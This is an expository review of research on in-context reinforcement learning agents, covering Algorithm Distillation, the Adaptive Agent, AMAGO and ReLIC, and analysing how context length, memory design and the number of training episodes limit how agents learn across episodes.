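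Later researchers have used contexts of similar length. For comparison, Ma and colleagues used Algorithm Distillation agents whose context held two episodes of Dark Key-to-Door, or four episodes of Dark Room or a set of robot-arm tasks. Algorithm Distillation needs a certain number of episodes in its context, so the context has to grow as episodes get longer. Schmied and colleagues enlarged the rooms to up to 40 by 20 cells, which lengthened the episodes and increased Algorithm Distillation's context length to up to 2,400. Their source algorithm also fell short of the best possible score in the larger rooms, so a weak result there could come from poor examples as well as from a short context.

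### Learning after the context is full

A 200-timestep context is full after four episodes of Dark Key-to-Door. If an agent could not improve after that, the rest of its learning curve would be flat. Laskin and colleagues ran their agents for 1,000 episodes in the Dark tasks and 160 in Watermaze. In Dark Key-to-Door, 1,000 episodes is 50,000 timesteps, or 250 times the length of the context.

In the hard version of Dark Room, the agent's performance kept rising well past the fourth episode. *In-context Exploration-Exploitation for Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Tomasi and Ghiassian, 2024) says that Algorithm Distillation needs hundreds of episodes to solve new grid-world tasks, and 200 episodes would fill a four-episode context 50 times. The simplest version of the ceiling claim, that improvement ends once the context is full, is therefore wrong for this method. The agent could keep improving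 in at least two ways.

First, the agent might improve in small steps. It estimates how good the play in its context is and plays slightly better. The new episodes then replace the old ones, and the agent bases its next estimate on them. Its behaviour can therefore preserve a conclusion after the episodes that supported it have left the context.

The LessWrong post proposes that the agent follows a simpler rule. If the context contains an episode that ended in reward, the agent goes to where that episode ended; otherwise it wanders more or less at random. Such an agent needs only one success to learn the task, but the average reward across many agents can still rise for a long time. Suppose a wandering agent has a 2% chance of finding the goal in each episode. Half of all agents will have found it after 34 episodes, 87% after 100 and 98% after 200. Each agent's reward curve jumps once, but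 the average of 100 runs rises smoothly, and Laskin and colleagues plotted that average. A comment under the post similarly describes thousands of timesteps passing through the context until the agent is working from the memory of one or two good episodes.

The test with pre-filled contexts gives some support to the first explanation. A half-trained source agent reaches the goal in some of its episodes, so an agent that simply returns to the last reward should become nearly optimal almost at once. But Laskin and colleagues found that the better those episodes were, the faster the agent improved. This isn't decisive, because worse episodes also contain fewer successes, which would also slow an agent that only returns to the last reward. The attention maps show that after 38 episodes the transformer attended to tokens from several episodes, which suggests it was using more than the latest success.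 Both explanations may be partly right, and the post itself suggests that the agent acts less competently when the behaviour in its context looks incompetent.

Either way, the context limits how much evidence the agent can combine at once, but it does not directly limit how long the agent can keep improving. This matters little in the Dark tasks, since one successful episode contains all the information the agent needs. On those tasks, Algorithm Distillation matched the final performance of RL², an agent trained by reinforcement learning over whole lifetimes, and on Watermaze it came within 13% of it. If the context did limit performance on the Dark tasks, the limit was close to the best possible score.

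According to the discussion under the post, the limit would matter more in a large environment with random outcomes, where the agent has to estimate probabilities from many observations while old ones keep dropping out of its context. If an agent spends all 200 timesteps of its context testing one action that succeeds about half the time, its estimate of the success rate has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. If it divides those timesteps evenly among 50 situations, it gets four observations of each and a standard error of 25 points. Playing longer does not reduce these errors unless the agent carries the information forward some other way. The experiments of Laskin and colleagues hardly test this case. Their task with random payoffs, a ten-armed bandit, lasted only 100 pulls, so the whole lifetime would fit in a 200-timestep context.

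### Fitting more learning into the same context

Hundreds of episodes is slow for a task that a careful agent can solve in a handful. Much of the delay comes from the source algorithm, which changes its policy only a little with each update, so a model that imitates it faithfully learns just as slowly. Dai and colleagues avoid this by training on episodes that don't have to come from a learning history. They label each episode by whether it beat all the earlier ones, and at deployment they always give the agent the label for a new best. Their agent solved new grid-world tasks in tens of episodes.

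Laskin and colleagues thinned out the learning histories. They ran A3C with a single copy of the agent on 2,048 Dark Key-to-Door tasks, for 2,000 episodes each, and kept only every tenth episode, which left 200 per task. Four consecutive episodes of a thinned history cover 2% of the source algorithm's learning, compared with 0.2% for a full history. The difference in skill between neighbouring episodes is also about ten times as large, so the transformer learns to make larger improvements from one episode to the next. The resulting agent learned much faster than the A3C algorithm it imitated.

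Running many copies of the source agent in parallel has a similar effect. With 100 copies, each update uses experience from all of them, but each copy's history is stored separately. Four episodes in one history therefore show the improvement A3C made from about 400 episodes of play. This is why Algorithm Distillation needed less experience than its source even when Laskin and colleagues did not thin the histories.

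At deployment there are no skipped episodes or parallel copies, so the agent has to make each improvement using only the experience in its own context. This works in Dark Key-to-Door because A3C needs many episodes to learn what can be inferred from a single success. When the source algorithm needs all that experience to average out noise, its larger improvements would be hard to reproduce from a tenth of the data.

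Thinning removes whole episodes, so it doesn't help if a single episode is too long for the context. Laskin and colleagues call this the main limitation of their method, because most environments of interest have long episodes and handling several episodes at once would take more powerful sequence models. Their own tasks have short episodes for this reason. They also think short contexts explain why earlier transformer agents showed no in-context reinforcement learning. The Decision Transformer of 2021, for example, had a context of 10 to 17 timesteps on Atari games that can last thousands.

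### Longer contexts for simulated robots

Beaussant and Mounsif (2025), in *Scaling Algorithm Distillation for Continuous Control with Mamba*, tested much longer contexts on simulated robots. They point out that the original result of two to four episodes came from relatively simple tasks with a few discrete actions, and that Laskin and colleagues had not studied longer contexts. Beaussant and Mounsif's contexts ranged from a few episodes to an entire thinned history. Because the robots' actions are continuous, the network predicts the action itself and is trained to minimise the squared error.

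Most of Beaussant and Mounsif's context-length results come from Mamba, a recurrent network. Mamba updates a fixed-size state as each token arrives instead of keeping every past token for attention, so its computation grows in proportion to the length of the sequence. Beaussant and Mounsif put each timestep into a single token and kept one episode in every 4 to 10, depending on the task. They say that keeping too few episodes makes learning unstable, while keeping too many takes more computation and can slow the agent's learning. Given their settings, a full history after thinning has at most 25,000 timesteps for Reacher-Goal and 50,000 for each of the other tasks, which is 250 to 500 episodes.

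| Task | What the agent has to discover | Timesteps per episode | Training tasks | Effect of context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher-Goal | Where to move the tip of a two-link arm | 50 | 70 | A shorter context learned more efficiently |
| Pusher-Goal | Where an object is and where to push it | 100 | 35 | Short contexts did very well; the full history did better |
| Ant-Dir | Which direction to run in | 200 | 30 | The longest context did best; shorter ones still learned |
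| Half-Cheetah-Vel | What speed to run at | 200 | 15 | Only the full history produced effective learning |

Half-Cheetah-Vel needed the longest context. Agents learned effectively there only with the entire thinned history, which was far longer than the two to four episodes suggested as a rule. Agents with less than the full history levelled off after their first attempt, although those with longer contexts still scored higher. In Pusher-Goal, agents with short contexts nearly solved new tasks on the first attempt, and Beaussant and Mounsif suggest that agents with the full history did better because they explored more.

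They conclude that the best context length depends on the complexity of the task, meaning the length of its episodes and the number of quantities that describe the robot's state and actions. This fits Reacher-Goal, the simplest of the four tasks, but doesn't explain why Half-Cheetah-Vel needed the full history and Ant-Dir did not. The two tasks have equally long episodes, and the ant is the more complicated robot. The hidden information in Half-Cheetah-Vel is a single target speed, so the long context is unlikely to be needed to store it.

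Mamba's design makes storage an even less likely explanation. A longer context gives Mamba more history to read, but the state that has to hold this history stays the same size. The benefit must therefore come from something else, such as training on longer sequences. The source algorithm for Half-Cheetah-Vel was Soft Actor-Critic, and Beaussant and Mounsif found that its performance could change suddenly and sharply. In a short excerpt, such changes could hide the underlying improvement that the network is supposed to imitate, while a full history would show it clearly.

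The small number of training tasks is another possible cause. Half-Cheetah-Vel had only 15, and in the quite different setting of Dark Key-to-Door, agents trained on 18 or fewer tasks did not learn at all. Beaussant and Mounsif did not vary the number of tasks and the context length separately, so their results cannot show how much each contributed. Even with its best context length, Algorithm Distillation performed worse on Half-Cheetah-Vel than Meta-Q-Learning, a method that trains by interacting with the tasks directly, but it performed better on two of the other three tasks.

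Beaussant and Mounsif also trained transformers of similar size on the same data. With each network at its best context length, Mamba did better than the transformer on all four tasks. Its lead was small on Reacher-Goal and Half-Cheetah-Vel and larger on Pusher-Goal and Ant-Dir, where the transformer did worse than every other method. They averaged each result over three training runs and ten unseen tasks, so the small differences deserve less weight than the large ones.

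### Longer contexts with thousands of tasks

A shortage of training tasks was much less of a problem in *XLand-100B* (Nikulin, Zisman and colleagues, 2024), which contains learning histories from nearly 29,000 tasks. The tasks are set in a grid world where the agent sees only its immediate surroundings and has to work out hidden rules, for example that two objects placed side by side turn into a third. A simpler companion dataset covers 10,000 tasks without such rules. Collecting the main dataset took 50,000 GPU hours.

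Algorithm Distillation was trained with contexts of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 4,096 timesteps on the simpler dataset, and with the three longer ones on the main dataset, for which the researchers considered 512 too short. The median episode lasts about 22 timesteps in the simpler dataset, so these contexts hold roughly 23 to 182 median-length episodes. In the main dataset the median is about 58 timesteps, so the contexts hold roughly 18 to 71. All of the contexts are far longer than the two to four episodes that were enough in the Dark tasks.

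Nikulin and colleagues then ran the agents for 500 episodes on each of 1,024 unseen tasks. On the simpler dataset, the average return rose from about 0.28 to 0.4. Agents trained on the main dataset reached a similar level more quickly. Nikulin and colleagues do not single out any context length as better. The source algorithm had finished with an average return of about 0.9 on both datasets, so its final skill does not explain the low scores. Lack of space is also an unlikely explanation, because the context had room for dozens of episodes.

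Insufficient training is a more plausible cause. When Nikulin and colleagues tested a 1,024-timestep agent on its own training tasks, it learned the simple ones but did worse as the number of hidden rules increased. They also found that returns improved as they raised the number of training tasks from 100 to 3,000, and that a single pass through the full dataset was not enough training. Longer contexts did not slow training, since a pass took 15 hours at 1,024 timesteps, 10 at 2,048 and 11.5 at 4,096, but they increased evaluation time from 20 to 50 minutes.

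The histories themselves may also be hard to learn from. Each history in the simpler dataset has 60,928 timesteps, so without thinning, a context of 1,024 covers 1.7% of it. If the source's return rose evenly from 0 to 0.9, it would rise by only about 0.015 within such a context, which is hard to notice when returns vary between episodes. In the main dataset, many histories also start with high rewards, because Nikulin and colleagues trained the source algorithm on many tasks at once before recording began, to help it with difficult ones. These histories show less improvement, which the researchers say could hurt performance.

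Changing what goes into the context can matter more than changing its length. Nikulin and colleagues also trained the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which learns to predict the best action, with contexts of up to 4,096 timesteps, but it failed to learn even on the simplest tasks. To find out why, they tested it on Dark Key-to-Door. When each observation included a marker for whether the agent already had the key, it learned to find both the key and the door. Without the marker, it found the key but not the door, and its reward levelled off at 1. Its context held only finished episodes, so it had no record of whether it had picked up the key in the current one. Adding more past episodes would not supply that information.

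## Experiments on memory and number of episodes in the Adaptive Agent

In Algorithm Distillation, the context length determines both how much history an agent can hold and how long a stretch of learning it trains on, so a failure with a short context could come from either. The Adaptive Agent has separate settings for the number of past activations it stores and the number of episodes it plays per lifetime in outer training. The Adaptive Agents Team varied both in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*.

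### Hidden rules in XLand 2.0

The agent sees its simulated 3D world, XLand 2.0, through a first-person camera. Each task combines a landscape, some coloured objects, a goal and a set of rules. As in the grid world of Nikulin and colleagues, the rules can turn objects that come together into other objects, and many tasks hide some or all of the rules from the agent.

In the task Wrong Pair Disappears, the agent must hold a black cube, but none exists at the start. One hidden rule turns the right pair of objects into the cube, and another destroys objects the agent needs. In one run the agent triggered the destructive rule in its first episode and scored 0, then scored 13 and 16 in the next two. That first episode contained the information about which pair to avoid. Later episodes don't provide this kind of information again, because the agent has no reason to retry the bad pair.

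The world runs at 30 frames a second and the agent observes every fourth frame, so its episodes of 75 to 300 timesteps last between 10 and 40 seconds. The network combines the camera image, the goal, the visible rules, the previous action and reward, and some timing information into a single vector at each timestep, so each timestep is one token. The longest training lifetime is 1,800 tokens long.

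The team measured learning on 1,000 unseen tasks, with separate lifetimes of 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 episodes. An agent's score is its reward in the last episode of a lifetime, divided by the best last-episode reward of a copy fine-tuned on the test tasks. Most comparisons use the 20th percentile of these scores, which the agent meets or exceeds on 80% of the tasks. The conference version of *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* reports a 20th-percentile score for the main agent of 0.04 with one episode and 0.61 with thirteen.

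Outer training included no lifetimes of 8 or 13 episodes. Thirteen of the longest episodes take 3,900 timesteps, more than twice the 1,800 of both the longest training lifetime and the agent's nominal memory. The percentile pools tasks of all lengths, and thirteen episodes fit into 1,800 timesteps if each lasts 138 or less. Improvement doesn't seem to stop sharply at 1,800 timesteps, but the late gains could have come mainly from these shorter tasks.

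### How 300 stored activations reach back 1,800 timesteps

The nominal figure of 1,800 comes from the design of the agent's network, a Transformer-XL. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2019) introduced this design in *Transformer-XL* for texts too long to process at once. The network processes a text in segments and stores each layer's activations, the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, so that later segments can attend to them. The Adaptive Agent stores the last 300 activations for each of its 6 layers, and multiplying the two numbers gives 1,800.

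Each layer can attend directly only to the last 300 timesteps. But the activations stored for layer 2 are outputs of layer 1, and each of those draws on the 300 timesteps before it. Layer 2 can therefore receive information from 600 timesteps back, and layer 3 from 900. With M stored activations per layer and L layers, the network can reach back at most M × L timesteps, here 300 × 6 = 1,800. *State-Space Modeling in Long Sequence Processing* (2024), a survey of recurrent and transformer networks, gives the same formula.

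Suppose the agent runs into a dead end at timestep 1 and needs to remember it at timestep 1,501, the start of the sixth episode. Layer 1 has to pick up the information by timestep 301, layer 2 by 601, layer 3 by 901 and layer 4 by 1,201. Layer 5 can then use it at 1,501. Every relay moves the information up one layer, so after six relays there are no layers left. A recurrent network feeds its state back into the same layer and has no such limit, a difference that Dai, Yang and colleagues point out.

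A reach of 1,800 timesteps is partly theoretical, because the network has to copy the information at every relay, often long before there is any sign that it will matter. The information can also be diluted. If every layer simply averaged over its 300 stored timesteps, the oldest 300 of the 1,800 timesteps would together make up 1/720 of the result, compared with 1/6 in a plain average over all 1,800. (1/720 is the chance that six random numbers between 0 and 1 add up to more than 5.)

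Transformers normally also have residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, so much of the signal bypasses attention. MIT HAN Lab's *Why Stacking Sliding Windows Can't See Very Far* argues that influence then decays exponentially, and that the practical reach of stacked windows is proportional to the window size and hardly depends on the number of layers. In an example from *what i've been reading* (2025), a set of notes on the same argument, 5% of the signal survives each relay, so five relays would leave about three parts in ten million. These estimates describe networks that spread their attention fairly evenly. A trained network can put nearly all its attention on a single timestep, so the estimates suggest that long relays are unlikely but don't rule them out.

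Training also does little to help the network relay information over long spans. The design of Dai, Yang and colleagues treats stored activations as fixed during weight updates, and the Adaptive Agent's updates process 80 timesteps at a time, about 11 seconds of play. These updates can improve how the network reads an old activation, but they give no direct signal about what the network should have stored in it more than 80 timesteps earlier.

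### Storing more activations

To test how much memory matters, the Adaptive Agents Team trained four agents that differed only in the number of stored activations. Each had a transformer with 23 million parameters and trained for the same number of steps on lifetimes of one to six episodes. The sizes in bytes below are calculated from the network's 6 layers and 576 numbers per activation, assuming 4 bytes per number.

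| Stored activations per layer | Nominal reach in timesteps | 300-timestep episodes in direct reach | Relays needed to recall timestep 1 at timestep 1,500 | Size of the store |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 600 | 0.3 | Out of reach | 1.4 MB |
| 300 | 1,800 | 1 | 5 | 4.1 MB |
| 500 | 3,000 | 1.7 | 3 | 6.9 MB |
| 700 | 4,200 | 2.3 | 3 | 9.7 MB |

Median and 20th-percentile scores rose with memory, and they rose more steeply when the agent had more episodes to learn from. This would be expected if the benefit comes from remembering earlier episodes, because a lifetime of one episode has at most 300 timesteps, and a memory of 300 timesteps already covers them.

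The team plotted the results on logarithmic axes, where the points fall roughly on straight lines. The vertical axis shows −log(1 − y), where y is the score, so equal distances on it represent equal proportional cuts in the gap to a perfect score. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 covers the same distance as going from 0.75 to 0.875. A straight line then means

1 − y = C · x^(−a),

where x is the memory length and C and a are constants. Each doubling of memory would remove the same fraction of whatever shortfall remains. Four memory sizes that span a factor of seven are thin evidence for a law of this form, however, and the gains would presumably level off once the store covers a whole lifetime directly.

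A larger memory also requires more compute. The agent with 700 stored activations per layer used about 5.8 billion arithmetic operations per frame to act, compared with just under 1 billion for the agent with 100. Longer memory still helped when the team compared the agents at equal total compute, even though the agent with the largest memory got only about a quarter as many training steps as the one with the smallest. The team suspects that inefficient code inflated the compute used for acting. Scores also increased with memory when they counted only the compute for weight updates, though less steeply than at equal training steps.

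A longer window doesn't help every network. *Short Window Attention Enables Long-Term Memorization* describes a model outside reinforcement learning that combines sliding-window attention with recurrent layers. Larger windows did not improve its performance on long contexts, because short windows made the model rely less on attention and train its recurrent memory better. The Adaptive Agent in the memory experiment had no recurrent layers, so information from outside the attention window had to pass through the relays.

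### Five episodes that should already fit

The most informative result is for lifetimes of five episodes, which last at most 5 × 300 = 1,500 timesteps and so fit within the nominal reach of the agent with 300 activations per layer. Scores in the fifth episode still kept rising as the nominal reach grew from 1,800 to 4,200 timesteps, which suggests that the agent with 300 activations per layer could not use everything within its nominal reach.

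The Adaptive Agents Team concludes that the transformer can more easily use activations it attends to directly than older information stored implicitly in other activations. The numbers in the table fit this explanation. Going from 300 to 700 activations increases the span the transformer can attend to directly from one long episode to more than two, and reduces the relays needed to recall the first timestep from five to three.

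M × L therefore overstates how much history the agent can use. The standard Adaptive Agent can attend directly to one episode in the longest tasks and four in the shortest. Laskin and colleagues first saw any learning from Algorithm Distillation with a context of about one episode, on far simpler tasks. An agent described as having a memory of 1,800 timesteps may behave more like one with a memory of a few hundred.

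The larger memories could also have helped because attention over 700 activations uses more computation per action than attention over 300. The team says that longer memory adds capacity that benefits the agent even when the whole lifetime fits in memory. The experiment can't separate this benefit from that of easier access to old timesteps.

A test with demonstrations gives some further support to the idea that direct reach is the limit that matters. A fine-tuned teacher played the first episode while the agent's memory recorded it, and the agent then took over. On tasks with a short path to the goal, the agent could follow the demonstration almost perfectly. On a task with a long, winding path, the demonstration didn't help, and the team suggests that it was too long to fit in the agent's memory. But no episode is longer than 300 timesteps, so this explanation makes sense only if the real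 limit is shorter than the nominal 1,800. After demonstrations that involved three or more hidden rules, the agent tended to remember only some of them. Memory may not be the whole reason, because outer training included no demonstrations.

### Training on more episodes

Agents trained on lifetimes of up to six episodes did not keep improving past thirteen episodes. By then, the longest lifetimes exceeded the agents' nominal memory, and all lifetimes had more episodes than any in training, so either could have prevented further improvement. In separate experiments, the Adaptive Agents Team raised the maximum number of training episodes from 6 to 24 and the nominal memory from 1,800 timesteps to 7,200, enough for 24 episodes of 300 timesteps.

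The team used subsampling instead of storing four times as many activations, which would have required more computation for every action. A small recurrent network called a GRU processes every timestep and mixes recent history into its output, and the transformer keeps only one in four of these outputs. Neighbouring camera images are very similar, so skipping some loses little, and the GRU's outputs can carry information about what happened in between. With 300 stored activations per layer, the agent can attend directly to a span of 1,200 timesteps, and 6 layers give a nominal reach of 7,200, while the transformer's store stays at 4.1 MB.

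The GRU is itself a form of memory, so it might have improved the scores without any subsampling, although it had done much worse than the transformer when it was the agent's only memory. To check this, the team trained an agent with the GRU and the original memory length. Its performance was close to the standard agent's.

| | Nominal memory of 1,800 timesteps | Nominal memory of 7,200 timesteps |
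|---|---|---|
| **Trained on up to 6 episodes** | No further improvement past 13 episodes | No better than with 1,800 |
| **Trained on up to 24 episodes** | Higher scores in later episodes | Highest scores in later episodes |

Training on more episodes improved the later scores even though the agent could store no more, so limited storage can't be the only reason the original agents stopped improving. The team's explanation is that longer lifetimes in training teach better strategies for exploring and for refining a solution. Another possible reason, which may also apply to the agents of Kwon and colleagues, is that an agent trained on six episodes has never been in a situation like the fifteenth. By then, its earliest attempts may no longer fit even in the nominal memory, which always covered the whole lifetime during training.

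Some of the agent's other inputs also go outside the range seen in training. For example, the agent receives the number of seconds left until its last episode begins. This number never exceeded 200 when the agent trained on six episodes of at most 40 seconds, but it starts at 1,880 in a lifetime of 48 such episodes. This is probably a minor factor, because the agent seems to make little use of the number. The team found that the main agent's score in its first episode was almost the same whether the lifetime had one episode or eight.

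Extra memory without extra training episodes brought no improvement. The team explains that the agent had not been trained to use the additional capacity. With up to 24 training episodes, the extra memory did help, and this combination gave the best results of the four. The team calls the longer training a prerequisite for subsampling to be effective. In this experiment, then, the number of training episodes was a tighter limit than memory.

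The evaluations ran for up to 48 episodes. In tasks with 40-second episodes, that is 32 minutes of play, or 14,400 timesteps, which is twice both the longest training lifetime and the nominal memory.

The team also concludes from the benefit of the larger memory that the agent combines knowledge from many episodes and does not just follow a simple rule based on the previous one. The evidence against the simple rule is stronger than the evidence that the agent combines many episodes. In the longest tasks, subsampling extended the agent's direct view from one episode to four, so the higher scores could come from easier access to the last four episodes, without any contribution from the twenty before them. Deleting the older activations while the agent plays and checking whether its score falls would settle the question.

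Each combination in the table was trained only once. To measure how much scores vary by chance, the team trained five agents of this size from different random starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores was at most 0.04 at the median and 0.02 at the 20th percentile, and the team says the differences in its ablations (experiments that change one component at a time) are much larger. If single runs have a standard deviation of 0.02, the difference between two runs has one of about 0.03, which is small enough to trust the large gains. But a result of "no better" could still hide a slight benefit or harm. The results for this experiment are also only 20th percentiles, which describe performance near the difficult end of the test set, so they might not show a benefit from extra memory on tasks the agent already handles well.

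The two memory experiments are also hard to reconcile. Agents trained on up to six episodes improved in the first experiment when their nominal memory grew from 1,800 timesteps to 4,200, but agents trained on the same number of episodes gained nothing in the second when it grew to 7,200. A lack of suitable training doesn't fully explain this, because six episodes can last 1,800 timesteps, six times the standard agent's direct reach. Even these agents therefore had plenty of older history in training that a longer direct reach would have made easier to use.

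Subsampling may have lost details that the larger memories in the first experiment kept. Or the gains in the first experiment may have come partly from extra computation, which subsampling is designed to avoid. The agents in the second experiment also trained for twice as many steps, which may have made the standard agent better at relaying old information, so a larger memory helped less. The team warns against comparing results across its experiments because the configurations differ. An agent with 1,200 unskipped activations per layer, trained on six episodes for the same number of steps, would show whether subsampling was responsible, but the published comparisons do not include one.

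## Longer windows: agents trained on thousands of steps, and language models

In the Adaptive Agent, information from outside the attention window had to pass from layer to layer. An agent that attends to its full history avoids this, but it must also train on long lifetimes, so a single weight update may involve thousands of timesteps.

### Training on whole lifetimes

*AMAGO* (Grigsby, Fan and Zhu, 2023) presents a way to train transformers on sequences thousands of steps long. The paper describes context length as the most important bottleneck for in-context agents, because it limits what an agent can remember and adapt to. The AMAGO agent therefore trains by default with a context that covers its whole lifetime.

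AMAGO learns off-policy, so it can train on old experience, including experience from earlier versions of its own policy. An on-policy method discards its data after updating and has to collect more. Long lifetimes are slow to collect, so reusing them saves a lot of time. Off-policy learning also lets Grigsby and colleagues relabel failed attempts as successes. If the agent set out for one corner of a maze and ended up in another, they can rewrite the stored instruction to name the place it reached. This relabelling was crucial in a large maze with lifetimes of 1,000 timesteps, where the agent hardly ever earned a reward by chance.

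Earlier off-policy agents usually had one sequence network for choosing actions, others for estimating future reward, and extra copies to keep training stable. Each weight update ran several of these networks over the whole sequence, which limited how long the sequence could be. AMAGO uses a single transformer for both choosing actions and estimating reward, and runs it once per update. Other researchers had found this kind of sharing unstable, so Grigsby and colleagues stopped the loss for choosing actions from altering the reward estimates. They also changed the transformer's layers, because an agent that learns to pick out one timestep among thousands produces very large attention scores, which can make training collapse.

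A long context is of little use if training gives distant rewards almost no weight. Reinforcement learning usually multiplies the value of a reward k timesteps away by γᵏ, and nearly all earlier in-context agents needed γ to be 0.99 or less to train stably. A reward 1,000 timesteps away counts for 37% of its value when γ is 0.999 but only about 0.004% when γ is 0.99, which leaves the agent almost no incentive to explore now for the sake of a much later episode. AMAGO normally acts with γ at 0.999 or higher, and it trains on several values of γ at once to make learning more reliable.

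In the longest test, the agent saw a cue at the first timestep that indicated which way to turn at the last. AMAGO learned the best policy at every length up to 10,000 timesteps, and GPU memory prevented longer tests. Attention can therefore recover a single fact from 10,000 timesteps ago, but this task doesn't require the agent to improve gradually over many episodes.

Grigsby and colleagues also varied the context length on robot-arm tasks with hidden goals. Performance on the training tasks was nearly the same at every length, but success on new tasks fell slightly as the context grew. They suggest that long contexts encourage overfitting when there are few training tasks. The agent could work out the goal from a short stretch of frequent rewards, so the extra history added little useful information.

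On a version of Dark Key-to-Door, AMAGO adapted several thousand timesteps sooner than an Algorithm Distillation agent. AMAGO trains on reward directly, so its adaptation isn't limited to the pace of recorded learning histories. But neither the robot-arm tasks nor Dark Key-to-Door requires thousands of timesteps of history, and Grigsby and colleagues say very few benchmarks within reach of academic researchers do.

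### Searching unfamiliar houses

In *ReLIC*, Elawady, Chhablani and colleagues (2024) built a task where a long history should help. A simulated robot searches a house it has never seen for small objects such as bowls, apples and tuna cans. In each episode it starts from a random place and has up to 500 timesteps to find one type of object. It can move forward 25 centimetres, turn by 30 degrees, tilt its camera or stop. It succeeds if it stops within 2 metres of the object and has it in view.

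The objects stay where they are for the whole lifetime, so a robot that passes a bowl while looking for an apple can use that memory when it has to find a bowl in a later episode. A house contains about 22 objects in random positions, so general knowledge about where people keep bowls doesn't help. Unlike a success in Dark Key-to-Door, finding the apple again may not help the robot find its next object, so the robot benefits from keeping old episodes in its context.

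ReLIC is a small transformer with 4.5 million parameters that uses full-history attention and one token per timestep. Its longest lifetimes have 64,000 timesteps, enough for at least 130 episodes. Elawady and colleagues trained it with PPO, a common on-policy method that runs the current policy in many simulators at once, updates the weights using the results, then collects new data.

An ordinary object-search agent typically updates after 128 timesteps in each of 32 simulators and needs about 50,000 updates, or 200 million timesteps in total. If the agent had to finish a whole lifetime before each update, the same number of updates would take about 6 billion timesteps, according to Elawady and colleagues. That figure fits lifetimes of about 4,000 timesteps, since 32 × 4,096 × 50,000 is about 6.5 billion. With lifetimes of 64,000 timesteps, the same calculation gives about 100 billion.

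To solve this, they update the agent many times during a lifetime, which they call partial updates. In the main experiments, a training lifetime has 4,096 timesteps, and the agent updates after every 256. At the first update it learns from 256 timesteps. At the second it reads all 512 timesteps so far, but only the latest 256 actions count towards the loss. This continues until the sixteenth update, when all 4,096 actions count. The agent therefore gets 16 updates per lifetime instead of one, and it trains on short histories as well as long ones. With 80 simulators, a billion timesteps of training give about 49,000 updates, close to the usual number.

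Partial updates require extra computation because the cached keys and values are out of date after each change in the weights, so the network has to process the history again. Elawady and colleagues also shuffle the earlier episodes after each update, which gives the agent more varied contexts to train on. An episode should be equally informative wherever it comes in the history.

Their other addition, Sink-KV, deals with a side effect of softmax. The attention weights sum to one, so a layer has to attend to something even when thousands of similar camera images contain nothing useful. Sink-KV adds a learned key and value to each layer, separate from anything the robot has seen. When nothing in the history is relevant, the layer can attend to this key instead of mixing in noise from old images.

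### What the robot learned from its history

Success rose from 23% in the first episode to 43% after 15 episodes. Elawady and colleagues also measured efficiency with a score that counts a failure as 0 and a success as the length of the shortest route divided by the length of the route taken. The average score rose from 0.07 to 0.188. Successful searches also became more direct, as their average score (the overall average divided by the success rate) rose from about 0.30 to 0.44.

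None of the four baseline agents improved from one episode to the next. One was ReLIC with attention limited to the current episode, so ReLIC's improvement must have come from using earlier episodes. Another was a Transformer-XL, the type of network used in the Adaptive Agent. It stored only 256 activations per layer, less than one full-length episode, and training became unstable with 1,024. Its failure doesn't show how well the design would work if it could attend directly to as many steps as ReLIC.

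Elawady and colleagues tested most of ReLIC's components in smaller houses, where success rates are higher.

| Component | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Partial updates | Success rose by 25% over the lifetime | Success started 40% lower and rose by 5% |
| Sink-KV | 90% success after 200 million timesteps of training | Under 40% after 200 million, and 64% after 300 million |
| Shuffled episodes | Better final success and faster learning in context | Final success 3% lower |

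The amount of outer training mattered just as much. After 52 million and 157 million timesteps of training, the agent did no better in later episodes than in the first. Between 262 million and 367 million timesteps, success in the first episode rose by only 2%, but success after 15 episodes rose by 10%. The network design and window length stayed the same, so the agent failed to improve across episodes early in training because it had not yet learned to use its history. Elawady and colleagues add that the training houses must be varied, since an agent that can memorise them does not need to learn to use its context.

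The content of the history also matters. When Elawady and colleagues filled the context with 16 demonstrations of short routes to objects, the robot's success rate was 5% higher than after 16 episodes of its own, even though it had never trained on demonstrations.

### Past the training horizon

Elawady and colleagues trained the best version of ReLIC for a billion timesteps on lifetimes of 4,096 timesteps, then ran it for about 32,000 timesteps, eight times the length of a training lifetime. Its success rate stayed above 50% after the first 20 episodes and passed 55% after 80, so most of the learning came early, but the extra history didn't lower its success rate.

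This is unusual, because full-history transformers often get worse past their training horizon. A likely reason is that ReLIC numbers the timesteps within each episode separately from the episodes, so the timestep number never goes above 500, however long the lifetime. Only the episode number goes beyond what the agent saw in training, and the shuffling had taught the agent not to rely on the order of episodes. Elawady and colleagues did not test this explanation directly.

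They also trained a separate agent on lifetimes of 64,000 timesteps, again with an update every 256 timesteps. Its success rate continued to improve over 175 episodes. The network has 4 layers, and each key and each value contains 256 numbers. At 4 bytes per number, its cache takes 8,192 bytes per timestep, or about 0.54 GB for the whole lifetime.

### The case against raw histories

Zighem and Vie (2026), in *Position*, argue that agents should stop reading raw histories because these don't scale. The history grows with every episode, and the computation needed for attention grows with the square of its length. If designers shorten the history to save computation, they lose the early exploration first, which Zighem and Vie say carries the most information about the task. Recurrent networks avoid this growth in computation, but their training signal fades over long sequences.

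One proposal is a table with one row for each combination of state and action. Each row records how many times the agent has tried the action in that state, the average reward, and how many times the action led to each possible next state. With S states and A actions, the table has S × A rows and S + 2 columns, no matter how long the agent plays. If the agent can always see which state it is in, the table keeps everything relevant from the history.

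Zighem and Vie trained a network only on randomly generated tasks to choose actions from such tables. On a 5-by-5 grid, the network typically needed 6 episodes to converge, compared with 53 for the standard algorithm UCB-VI. On Frozen Lake, a slippery grid with holes, it needed 27 episodes and UCB-VI needed 46.

ReLIC is a counterexample to the strongest form of their argument. Its small transformer used 64,000 timesteps of raw history, including all of its early exploration, and stored everything in about half a gigabyte. But a lifetime ten times as long would need ten times the storage and about a hundred times as many attention scores in training. ReLIC improved slowly after 20 episodes, which suggests that the robot might gain little from the longer lifetime.

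The table would not work for ReLIC's robot anyway. Zighem and Vie acknowledge that their method breaks down when the agent can't observe the full state. The robot has a camera and knows how far it has moved since the start of the episode, but it starts each episode in an unknown place and first has to work out where it is.

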